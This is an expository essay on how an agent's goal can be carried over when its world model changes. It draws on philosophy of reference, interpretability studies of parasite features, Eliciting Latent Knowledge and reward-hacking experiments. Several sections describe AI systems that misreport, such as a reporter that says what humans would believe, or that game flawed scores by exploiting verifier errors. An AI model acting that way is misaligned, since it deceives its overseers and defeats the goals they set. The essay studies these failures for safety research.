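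The objection works by choosing a relation to fit the theory. Suppose a theory says that three unknown objects form a line of descent, in which the first is the parent of the second and the second is the parent of the third. We can take a red, a blue and a green teacup and define a relation that holds only from red to blue and from blue to green. The teacups now have the required structure. So if we know only that *some* relation has this structure, we have learned only that there are at least three things. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman, who revived the objection in 1985, concluded that "only cardinality questions are open to discovery".

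A refinement check is less vulnerable because the new model's steps are fixed in advance, and φ can't add others. In de Blanc's corridor, where the sensor gives different readings at the two ends, the old model's only automorphism is the one that changes nothing. With a neural network, however, someone first has to decide which patterns of activity count as which states. If the map can be any function, they can assign patterns to states in whatever way produces a match.

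Hilary Putnam applied the idea to language. Suppose we pair every cat with a cherry and every mat with a tree. We then take "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to trees, and say that a cherry "is on" a tree exactly when the cat paired with the cherry is on the mat paired with the tree. If we reinterpret every other word to match, all true sentences stay true. The truth of what people say therefore can't determine what their words refer to.

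An obvious answer is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam called this "just more theory", since one can reinterpret "cause" along with every other word. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands the constraint, which is that a correct interpretation has to match the actual causes, not merely make our *sentence* about causes true.

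Lewis's distinction has a practical counterpart. Suppose the designer adds a variable "sunlight" to the old model, with the rule that room B gets sun in the morning. If φ may translate "sunlight" as anything, the swapped map can translate it as shade and still satisfy the rule, so the rule is just more theory. If a light sensor feeds the same signal into both models and φ must leave that signal unchanged, the swapped map breaks the rule.

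Lewis preferred a different constraint, on the things referred to. Most possible classes of things are arbitrary, and only a few follow real similarities in nature. His example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in a cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his own left shoe. People can refer to it, but an interpretation that uses such objects needs a good reason. Some defenders of Russell's view reply to Newman similarly, counting only natural or causally significant relations, which would exclude the one between the teacups. Demopoulos objects that theories also make significant claims about relations that are not natural.

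Others reply that some terms, such as "extended", apply to both observable and unobservable things, so their meaning can't be reinterpreted. Demopoulos answers that even then, the structural claim adds nothing to the observations except how many objects there are. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman never showed that structural knowledge is uninformative, and that such knowledge may be the most we can hope for.

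Whoever is right about science, a goal usually depends on more than structure. A preference for natural categories would rule out many strange maps, but it can't distinguish rooms A and B, which are equally natural. A causal connection can, because the person who wrote U(B) = 1 had a particular room in mind, perhaps after standing in it.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result for neural networks that resembles Newman's objection. Distributed alignment search, the method that finds a match by swapping internal values between runs, normally restricts the alignment map to rotations. They asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. In that case a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

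1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activity leads to it.
4. The network has room for all the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
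5. The network performs the task correctly on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 if its weights are random and we ignore rounding.

The proof works because such a powerful map can do the computing itself. Each layer's activity identifies the input, so the map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it and store a variable's value in a separate coordinate. After someone swaps the value in that coordinate, the inverse of the map can compute the algorithm's new answer and produce activity that makes the network give that answer. Every swap therefore has the predicted effect, whatever the network was doing before.

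In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Using non-linear maps, they got a perfect score on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't satisfy its fifth assumption.

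They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but the most powerful map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training started. The scores of linear maps tracked the model's progress much more closely.

Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work for new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random network. The trained network still gave a perfect score with a non-linear map and a reasonably high one with a linear map.

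Another of their experiments shows that the amount of data matters. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, they looked for a variable that copies the first of the four objects. With 1,000 training swaps, the non-linear map scored over 99% on those same swaps. With 1.28 million, it couldn't get above 55%, even on the training data. A map of limited size can memorise a small set of swaps, so a high score on such a set is weak evidence that the map is right.

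Linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way, while a match found with very flexible maps may be meaningless. Small networks trained to repeat sequences do store a causal variable non-linearly. But Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained language model that does, which is a reason to try linear maps first. They also mention neuroscientists who think even arbitrary linear maps are too permissive.

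### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the neuroscientists' worry applies to language models too. It begins with a thought experiment about an English language model in which one direction of a layer's activity controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The experiment adds a neuron to that layer. The neuron is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input.

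Now test the absurd hypothesis that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural. Let g be the value of the inert neuron and n the position along the direction that controls the verb, with a plural verb whenever n is above 0. Suppose "the man" gives g = −1 and n = −0.5, and "the woman" gives g = 1 and n = −0.5. Both take a singular verb. Rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, so that one of the new coordinates is

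z = (g + n)/√2

Copying z from "the woman" into the run on "the man" raises z by √2, which raises both g and n by 1. Now n is 0.5, so the network continues "the man" with "are". The swap has the effect the hypothesis predicts, even though nothing in the network uses g.

A parasite feature is a match of this kind. One direction distinguishes the inputs, an unrelated direction steers the output, and the alignment map joins them. *Parasite Features* proves that a linear map can always do this if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction and each group is compact enough. A linear map can stretch a small difference until it is large enough to change the network's output. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but they need a wider separation because they can't stretch differences.

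The extra neuron isn't needed in real models. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the false rule about gender with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map applies a rotation, then a linear transformation to just two coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best of these maps shifted the odds towards the predicted verb by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of 12 or 13.

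Nobody would believe that English works like that, so this parasite does no harm. The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is sensible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, so it might do the same. If it does, copying the "carry" variable from a run on 18 + 11, which has no carry, into the run on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations found no such variable, but the slightly more flexible maps did.

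Two further tests suggest that the variable was a parasite. First, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, which makes no arithmetical sense. Each of these maps had the requested effect in at least 96.6% of cases. Second, they removed the two dimensions that the original map used. The model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with about 99.1% when two random dimensions were removed, so it hardly needed the variable that the search had found. These results aren't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the model may store a carry in some non-linear form.

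For an agent with a goal, a parasite would mean that φ depends partly on something unrelated to the goal. In the example with g and n, z rises with n even if g stays the same. If z were supposed to indicate "the box is in room B", an agent could raise its score by changing whatever drives n, without moving the box.

### What better tests can rule out

Testing on held-out inputs exposes a map that has memorised its training data, as the experiment with new names did. But it doesn't expose a parasite, because the two directions that the map joins also work for new inputs. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, a map made a sentence's topic control whether Llama classified the sentence as positive or negative. The map was trained on words such as "movie" and "meal" and tested on new ones such as "concert" and "breakfast". On the test sentences, swapping topics still multiplied the odds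 of the intended answer over the other one by about 37.

A better check for parasites is to test hypotheses that are known to be false, as with the carry that changes a sum by 7. For the box, a developer could write several wrong versions of the old model, such as one in which the weather decides which room the box is in. If the search matches the network to those as well, a good score for the real old model is little evidence that the map found is the right one. This check requires someone who knows the subject well enough to tell which hypotheses are false.

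The geometry of the match is also evidence. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for a genuine feature, verb agreement with a singular or plural subject, the direction that distinguished the inputs lined up with the one that steered the output. For the two parasites, the directions were at right angles. But a right angle doesn't prove that two directions are unrelated, and the paper doesn't fully define "unrelated". It gives conditions that should usually be enough, such as the two features having nothing to do with each other in the training data.

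Preferring simple maps, testing them on new inputs and comparing them with known structure could together make a match much more credible. None of these checks would reveal that the robot has swapped two rooms that behave alike, because the map with the rooms swapped is just as simple, works just as well on new inputs and fits everything the old model contains.

### Designations

Verifiers avoid the swap because a refinement mapping has to leave the visible variables unchanged as well as match the structure. But someone still has to decide what those variables mean, as with the bits that could stand for −3 or −4.

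In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson connect a formal description to the world by giving each basic term a "designation", an informal explanation of its meaning that lets people recognise an instance. For example, one could designate mother(x, m) as "m is the genetic mother of x", which excludes adoptive mothers and stepmothers. Other terms, such as maternal grandmother (the mother of one's mother), then need only a formal definition.

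No proof can check a designation, because a designation connects a term to the world. But it can be more or less precise. "The box is in room B" left open whether the whole box has to be past the wall. "The centre of the box is east of the wall" would have settled that in advance. It would also have excluded the swapped rooms, because east is a direction people can find with a compass.

A network's internal activity comes without designations, so something else, most obviously sensors, has to connect it to the world. If both models receive the same camera images, the images can serve as visible variables, and φ must map each state in one model to a state in the other that predicts the same images. This is enough for a goal about the ends of the corridor, which the sensor identifies, but not for a goal about something the sensors don't determine.

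Another option is to run both models side by side for a while before retiring the old one. Each moment then yields a pair of states, one from each model, that describe the same situation. This works only as far as the old model's states track the world. In the two-room world, the old model must have started with the right room, because its sensors could never correct a wrong one.

People can also supply labels. The owner carries the box into the eastern room, tells the developer "this is B", and the developer records the new model's state. One reliable label is enough in the two-room world, and nine are enough for the ten storerooms, since the last follows by elimination. Even unreliable labels work well if their mistakes are independent. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong and both maps are equally likely at first, one label makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of the map it supports,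 and three that agree make them 19³ to 1, or 6,859 to 1.

It is a strong assumption that labelers' errors are independent, though. If a video misleads one person about the position of the box, it will probably mislead others who watch it too. More labels would then only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

### A translator that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, builds the hardest version of the problem around mistakes of this kind. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the system, a network called the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People who watch the video would still see a diamond,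 but the predictor may well represent the theft internally, because it has to model the screen to forecast the video.

The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal activity. They train it on situations where people are sure of the answer. The reporter serves as φ, translating the predictor's state into the terms people use to think about the vault.

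A model can do well in this training in two quite different ways. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts and reports what a person who watched the video would believe.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
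| A thief has taken it, and the video shows an empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief has taken it, and the video shows a picture of it | No | Yes | No, if the labels are all correct |

The two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, agree on all the training data, so no score computed from that data can distinguish them. In the two-room world, one correct label resolves the ambiguity, but here that label would have to come from a situation in which people can't tell what happened. If a few such situations get into the data with the wrong labels, training would favour the human simulator, because it predicts those mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

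People could add more cameras or use AI systems to help them inspect the evidence. This would let them label more cases, which may be enough for many purposes. But it doesn't help with thefts that still look fine after every inspection, and a system that searches over many plans may find ones that lead to such thefts.

Christiano and colleagues point out that a preference for simple reporters could easily favour simulating a person over direct translation. If the predictor represents the world in concepts very unlike ours, direct translation may need a long and intricate function. Simulating a person sounds complicated too, but its complexity doesn't grow in the same way as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. The researchers also considered other penalties, including one on the time a reporter takes to compute its answer, and for each they described a conceivable case in which it would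 fail. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and awarded 32, but no proposal solved the problem.

Their standard is deliberately severe, since one conceivable counterexample is enough to reject a method. Later experiments addressed the easier question of what happens in actual language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used a logical constraint instead of labels. Because a statement and its negation can't both be true, they looked for a direction in the network's activity that assigns the pair probabilities adding up to 1, with one of them close to 1. On average, this method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

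The condition has the same symmetry as the two rooms, because the probabilities still add up to 1 if a probe swaps true and false for every statement. A single labelled statement would break the symmetry. The word "and" could also break it, because swapping true and false turns "and" into "or".

Arbitrary features can also satisfy the condition just as well as truth does, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. When they added either "banana" or "shed" to each text at random, the method often found a probe that detected which word had been added. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, the probe sometimes tracked her opinion instead of the right answer, which makes it a small-scale version of the human simulator.

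Results with labels have been more encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They fitted linear probes to the models' activity on questions without Bob, which the models answered truthfully, then tested the probes on questions with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would have repeated the model's mistakes. The best method instead recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When the questions with Bob were also harder than those used to fit the probe, it recovered 75%.

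So a simple probe can track what a network represents as true, even when the network gives a different answer. But these models had learned to give true answers in some contexts and false ones in others, which may have made the two easier to separate inside the network than truth and human belief would be in the vault. Mallen and colleagues could also calculate the 89% only because they knew the right answer to every test question.

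## What if the old model was wrong, or the agent goes where the map was never tested?

The checks described so far assume that every state in the new model has a correct counterpart in the old one. Some states have none, because the old model left something out or described something that doesn't exist. Program verification mostly avoids this problem because it treats the abstract specification as the standard. If a program takes a step that the specification forbids, the program is wrong and someone fixes it. But when an agent replaces its world model, the new model is usually more accurate. If only the new model has a hatch between the rooms, a developer could make the proof succeed by deleting the hatch, but the new model would then omit something that exists in the building.

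The old model still matters, though, because it is the only place where anyone has stated the goal. The agent should trust the new model about the facts and the old one about what to achieve, whereas a specification settles both. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, use the term "contracted model" for the one that captures all the requirements and serves as a contract between the people who specify a system and the people who build it. They also admit that engineers learn, with practice, to put into the abstract model only those details that won't spoil the proof later, which makes refinement look easier than it is. Someone who states a goal for a learning agent can't do this, because they don't know what the later model will contain.

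### A doorway, six panels and a second room

Suppose the robot leaves the box in the doorway. The refinement proof succeeds, but the old model has no state for a box that is half in each room, so the score again depends on where someone chose to put the cutoff.

Suppose the robot gets a screwdriver and takes the box apart into six panels. Each panel can lie in either room, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, 62 of which have panels in both rooms. φ depends on the centre of the box, which no longer exists, so the goal is no longer well defined, as de Blanc warned. A programmer could extend φ by using the panels' centre of mass. The proof might then succeed again, and the robot would get full marks for a pile of panels in room B.

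Finally, suppose the new sensors show that room B is really two rooms, a study and a boiler room. φ sends both to B, and every step still maps to something the old model allows. Both rooms therefore score 1, even though the owner may have been thinking only of the study.

The refinement check gives a warning only for the dismantled box, and the warning stops once someone extends φ. For the doorway and the second room, the proof is valid, but it is unclear what the owner wanted.

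### Retrenchment

Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton introduced retrenchment in 1998 for pairs of models between which refinement almost holds. *Retrenchment* (1999) motivates the idea with an example from arithmetic. Specifications usually use whole numbers of any size, but a computer stores numbers only up to some maximum. At that maximum, the specification still allows adding one, but the program reports an error. No sensible refinement connects the two, although most engineers would be satisfied with the program.

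One could write the limit into the specification, but doing this for many quantities would make the normal case hard to find. *Retrenching the Purse* (Banach, Jeske and colleagues, 2007) points out that n limited quantities give one case in which all are within bounds and up to about 2ⁿ − 1 in which at least one isn't. For ten quantities, that means up to about 1,023 exceptions.

To compare the two proof obligations, let s be a state of the abstract system and x a state of the detailed one, with a prime for the state after a step. The inputs are i and j, and the outputs are o and p. G(s, x) means that the states match, which for a refinement mapping is s = φ(x). In the version of refinement that Banach and colleagues start from, the engineer has to prove

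G(s, x) and x → x′ ⇒ there is a step s → s′ with G(s′, x′), i = j and o = p

For retrenchment, the engineer has to prove

G(s, x) and P and x → x′ ⇒ there is a step s → s′ with either (G(s′, x′) and O) or C

Each operation, such as "push", has its own P, O and C:

- P, the within relation, limits the claim to certain starting states and inputs.
- O, the output relation, describes how the outputs correspond when the step goes normally.
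- C, the concedes relation or "concession", describes what is true instead when the two systems part ways.

Banach and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of numbers that can grow without limit in the abstract system but is a list with room for ten in the program. If someone adds an eleventh number, the abstract collection grows to eleven, while the program outputs "FULL" and enters an overflow state. The concession for "add" specifies this pair of outcomes. If someone tries to take a number from an empty list, the program outputs "EMPTY", but the abstract system has no step for a concession to compare with this, so the within relation has to exclude the case.

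In the building with the locked door, the concession for "push" would be that the box has gone through the hatch, so it is in A in the new model but still in B in the old one. But the old model has no operation for taking the box apart. Retrenchment allows the detailed system to have extra operations like this, and the proof obligation doesn't cover them.

With this flexibility, the engineer loses the main benefit of refinement. In a refinement proof, each step ends in matching states, so the argument can continue for the whole run. After a concession, the states may no longer match, and the argument stops. In the list example, a user can reset the program to an empty list, but the abstract collection still contains eleven numbers and has no step that empties it. So an invariant of the abstract system may fail in the program after the first concession.

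A retrenchment can also hold trivially. If P is never true, there is nothing to prove, so the method connects any two systems that share operations. Banach and colleagues therefore insist that people who know the application must judge whether the relations are reasonable. They describe a good retrenchment as "like refinement except round the edges".

### The electronic purse

Their main case study is Mondex, a smartcard electronic purse that a team at NatWest Bank developed in the mid-1990s. People used it for everyday shopping in a trial in Swindon. One card pays another directly, so a flaw could let someone create money. The developers proved by hand that their detailed design refined an abstract model, and the purse became the first product to reach level E6 of the ITSEC security standard. Another team later checked a published version of the proof by machine in about a month and found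 only minor omissions.

The proof covered two security properties: no transfer may create money, and the system must account for all money, including any lost on the way. In the abstract model, a transfer is a single step that either succeeds or loses the money. In the detailed model, the two cards exchange a request, a payment and an acknowledgement. Whether the money will arrive is determined earlier in the abstract model than in the detailed one, so the developers used a backward simulation.

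The need for a refinement also influenced what they left out. Banach and colleagues list four requirements that the published proof omitted or idealised:

| Requirement | In the proof | On the card | What retrenchment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction numbers | No limit | A large limit | A concession at the limit, which designers can set so high that no purse reaches it in its lifetime |
| Log of failed transfers | Unlimited room | Room for about five entries | A concession in which the purse blocks itself |
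| Codes for clearing the log | A different code for every possible log | Two logs can share a code | A concession in which the system loses track of money |
| Balance enquiries | Left out | An enquiry during a transfer can show a different balance from the abstract model | A statement of the temporary difference |

The log is the evidence for recovering lost money. In a paper on the full log, Banach, Jeske and colleagues add a state that the purse enters when it fills the last space in its log. The purse then starts no more transfers and displays "Purse blocked. Go to bank." The bank copies the log into a central archive and then clears the log.

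The clearing code is a more serious problem. After copying the log, the archive sends the purse a code that it computes from the entries. The original proof assumed that different logs always have different codes. The real card used a hash function, which turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, so two logs can occasionally have the same code. If the archive holds the wrong entries and they happen to give the right code, the purse deletes the only record of the missing money. In their paper on this problem, Banach, Jeske and colleagues write an explicit concession that the system no longer accounts for all the money. The theorem now includes the failure of one of the two properties the developers set out to prove.

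They then argue, outside the proof, that this is acceptable. Trying every 256-bit code at a rate of one per millisecond would take far longer than the age of the universe. A forger also wouldn't gain any money, since a wrongly cleared log only makes lost money harder to trace. But the analysis led them to worry more that anyone who could forge a clearing code could probably also forge a payment message, which would create money. The proof had assumed that nobody can forge messages, and the developers had justified this assumption separately.

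An agent's developers would benefit from a similar list of mismatches, with a decision about each. The Mondex engineers understood both models and knew where they differed, but with a learned model, someone has to find the differences first, for instance by running the refinement check and collecting the steps that fail. That search would miss the study and the boiler room, because no step fails there.

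### Reattach the goal, stay cautious or ask

A concession records that the models disagree, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do about it. One policy is to attach the goal to whatever the old term turned out to refer to. In the Arbital essay *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He recommends that, by default, when X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes over X's value. A warm summer is then still better than a cold winter. He acknowledges that people who instead decided warmth doesn't exist and stopped caring about it would be just as consistent, so the default is a recommendation about values and can't be proved.

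This works best when the old term corresponds to one thing in the new model, as heat does. It is harder when the old term covered several things, such as the heat of a fire and the "heat" of chili peppers. By default, the study and the boiler room would both inherit room B's value, but the owner might change her mind once she knew there were two rooms.

Sometimes the nearest real thing is the wrong choice. People once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. If someone had decided that caloric was what made heat good, then learned that it doesn't exist, they might transfer that value to electricity because it also flows. Yudkowsky suggests going back to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and starting again. An agent whose only goal is U can't do this, because U doesn't record why anyone wanted the box in room B. A heap of panels may be just as good as the box if the owner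 wanted firewood, but it's useless to her if she wanted storage.

A more cautious policy is to keep several readings of the goal and prefer plans that do well under all of them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the world they had in mind:

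P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in that world)

A larger β means more trust in the designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the written one. In the paper's example, a designer thinks of grass, dirt paths and a target, but the robot later comes across lava. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it would have produced the same behaviour in a world without lava, so the robot can't tell from the written reward which kind is the true one. A robot that plans for the worse possibilities walks round the lava, while one that takes the written reward literally walks through it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree about some squares, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed.

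Caution works well when the agent can avoid the doubtful states. The robot can put the box well inside room B, where it counts under every reading. But suppose it has to choose between the study and the boiler room. The boiler room scores 0 if only the study counts, and the study scores 0 if only the boiler room counts. The worst case is 0 wherever the box ends up, so the cautious robot has no reason to move it.

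The robot also needs a list of possible true rewards that includes the right one, and a prior over them. That prior has to serve as the "meta-preferences" that de Blanc's critic asked for. Computing the exact answer is intractable in all but small cases, because it means solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations and ran their tests in small grid worlds.

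The remaining policy is for the agent to stop and ask its owner, who can say in a sentence which of the two rooms she meant. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that asking can work even when some mistakes are permanent. Without help, an agent facing two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to disaster, can't tell which is which. Their agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is unlike those it has seen. In the long run, its average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks less and less often.

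The theorem needs a measure of how similar two states are, and what the agent learned in one state has to carry over to similar ones. The more dimensions the measure has, the more slowly the guarantee improves. With n dimensions, the guaranteed limit on the total shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring factors that grow more slowly. To reduce the limit on the average shortfall tenfold, the agent needs about 10,000 times as many steps if n is 1, and 10²² times as many if n is 10. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows that if the mentor's way of acting is too complicated to learn, any algorithm will, in general, either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

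When an agent changes its world model, its measure of similarity may change too. A heap of panels is close to a box if the measure compares the positions of pieces of wood, but far from one if it compares shapes. The purse can reliably stop and send its owner to the bank because it only has to count to five, but it has no comparable way to detect that a clearing code came from the wrong archive entries.

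The agent also has to find the people it should ask. Arbital's article on *ontology identification* warns that if the old model defined "programmers" in terms of carbon atoms, an agent that now sees only quantum fields could lose track of them. The article suggests that the agent instead identify them as the cause of its own code, which would have to be recognisable in the new model.

### New sensors and new actions

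A refinement proof covers every state that the detailed system can reach, however rare. Fixed inputs and outputs make this easier. Banach and colleagues let engineers change the inputs and outputs while they are still working out the contracted model, but not in the more detailed models below it, because users would notice. An agent that keeps learning may never reach a point where its inputs and outputs stop changing. Someone may give it a new camera, or it may discover an unintended use for its gripper.

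A new action can make new states reachable. Before the robot had a screwdriver, "the box is in one piece" was an invariant, and a proof about φ could ignore states where the box was in pieces. With the screwdriver, the invariant is false, and someone has to redo every proof that relied on it. If φ is a learned map, there may be no such proof, and so nothing to alert anyone to the problem. The developers fitted and tested φ on intact boxes, but it may output "A" or "B" for a heap of panels because the network gives some output for every input.

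New sensors can also reveal facts that the old goal doesn't cover. If the robot gets a thermometer and learns that the boiler room is hot enough to ruin the box's contents, this doesn't affect the pulled-back goal, because U has no term for temperature. A method that compares the two models' sensor readings, such as de Blanc's, also has no temperature readings from the old model to compare the new ones with.

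### Searching for the map's mistakes

Even if the robot's sensors and actions stay the same, developers usually test a learned map on a sample of states. Suppose φ is right for 99.9% of states and wrongly gives the other 0.1% the top score. A test on 1,000 random states would miss every one of these errors 37% of the time. But a robot that scores 10,000 random options will meet at least one with probability

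1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

and will meet ten on average. How often it chooses one depends on how many options really achieve the goal. If it picks at random among those with the top score, the chances are:

| Options that really achieve the goal | Chance that the chosen option is a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

So the same map can be adequate for an easy goal and nearly useless for a hard one. For the chance of any error among 10,000 options to be only 1%, the map's error rate must be about one in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a developer would need about 3 million test cases without an error, drawn from the same kind of options that the robot considers.

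With graded scores, the problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study it for best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. They call it inevitable that true quality first rises with n and then falls, but their theorem shows only that, under its conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once, so it can also keep rising. If there is a peak, a developer can look for it and stop searching there, but this requires some examples whose true quality is known.

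*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes experiments with simulated robots. A robot's control network proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second program, the verifier, simulates each one, scores its safety and progress, and picks the best. This is close to choosing plans by U(φ(x)), with the simulation serving as φ. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier, such as 10-centimetre noise in the predicted positions of objects, but left the robot's actual environment unchanged.

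In a task with a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the average predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward of the same choices fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, though with a perfect verifier it always did at the higher numbers of candidates. In a task where the robot had to hand over a drink, its success rate fell from 50% to 10%. Those rates come from only ten runs each, and Khattar and colleagues selected these tasks because they show the effect clearly. Across all 60 test cases, searching with a faulty verifier still helped a little:

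| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Their analysis of unsafe choices is more worrying. They applied a rule that never selects an action the verifier predicts to be unsafe. With noisy positions, the rule still selected an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. As they point out, no rule based on the verifier's predictions can remove these choices, because the verifier predicts no violation. An agent that asks for help only when its own map indicates a problem would miss them for the same reason.

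Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, with better odds for higher scores, helped somewhat. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly. But the best degree of randomness depended on the type of error, which a developer may not know. Adjusting the weights of safety and progress helped in some tasks and did harm in others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which using several learned scores together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Several maps trained on intact boxes could all make the same mistake about the panels.

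### Checking again after every update

Arbital's article on *ontology identification* notes that programmers who connect a goal to a model by inspecting the model may have to inspect it again each time it changes. It also suggests describing the goal's objects by their structure (for example, carbon atoms as things that each bond to four others of the same kind) and having a program search every new model for that structure. This would save work, but people would still have to check what the program found.

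For the robot, a full check before it acts on a new model would involve several jobs:

1. Keep the original model and its labelled examples, and map the new model directly to it, since errors add up along a chain of maps.
2. Run the step check and sort the failures into errors in the map, errors in the old model and cases that the old model doesn't cover.
3. List the new sensors and actions, and find out which invariants they break.
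4. Let the planner search for high-scoring plans, and have people examine those plans as well as random ones.
5. Ask the owner about every case that the old goal doesn't settle, and record the answers.

The labelling alone takes a lot of work. If about 3,000 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Repeating this for a model that changes every week takes about 156,000 labels a year, and by the calculation above, an error rate of 0.1% can still be far too high for a robot that searches widely.

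Examining the planner's highest-scoring plans finds the errors that matter most, but correcting them changes the scores, and the next search may find other errors. Language-model developers face a similar problem with reward models, networks they train to predict people's ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between predicted and true reward grows as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before.
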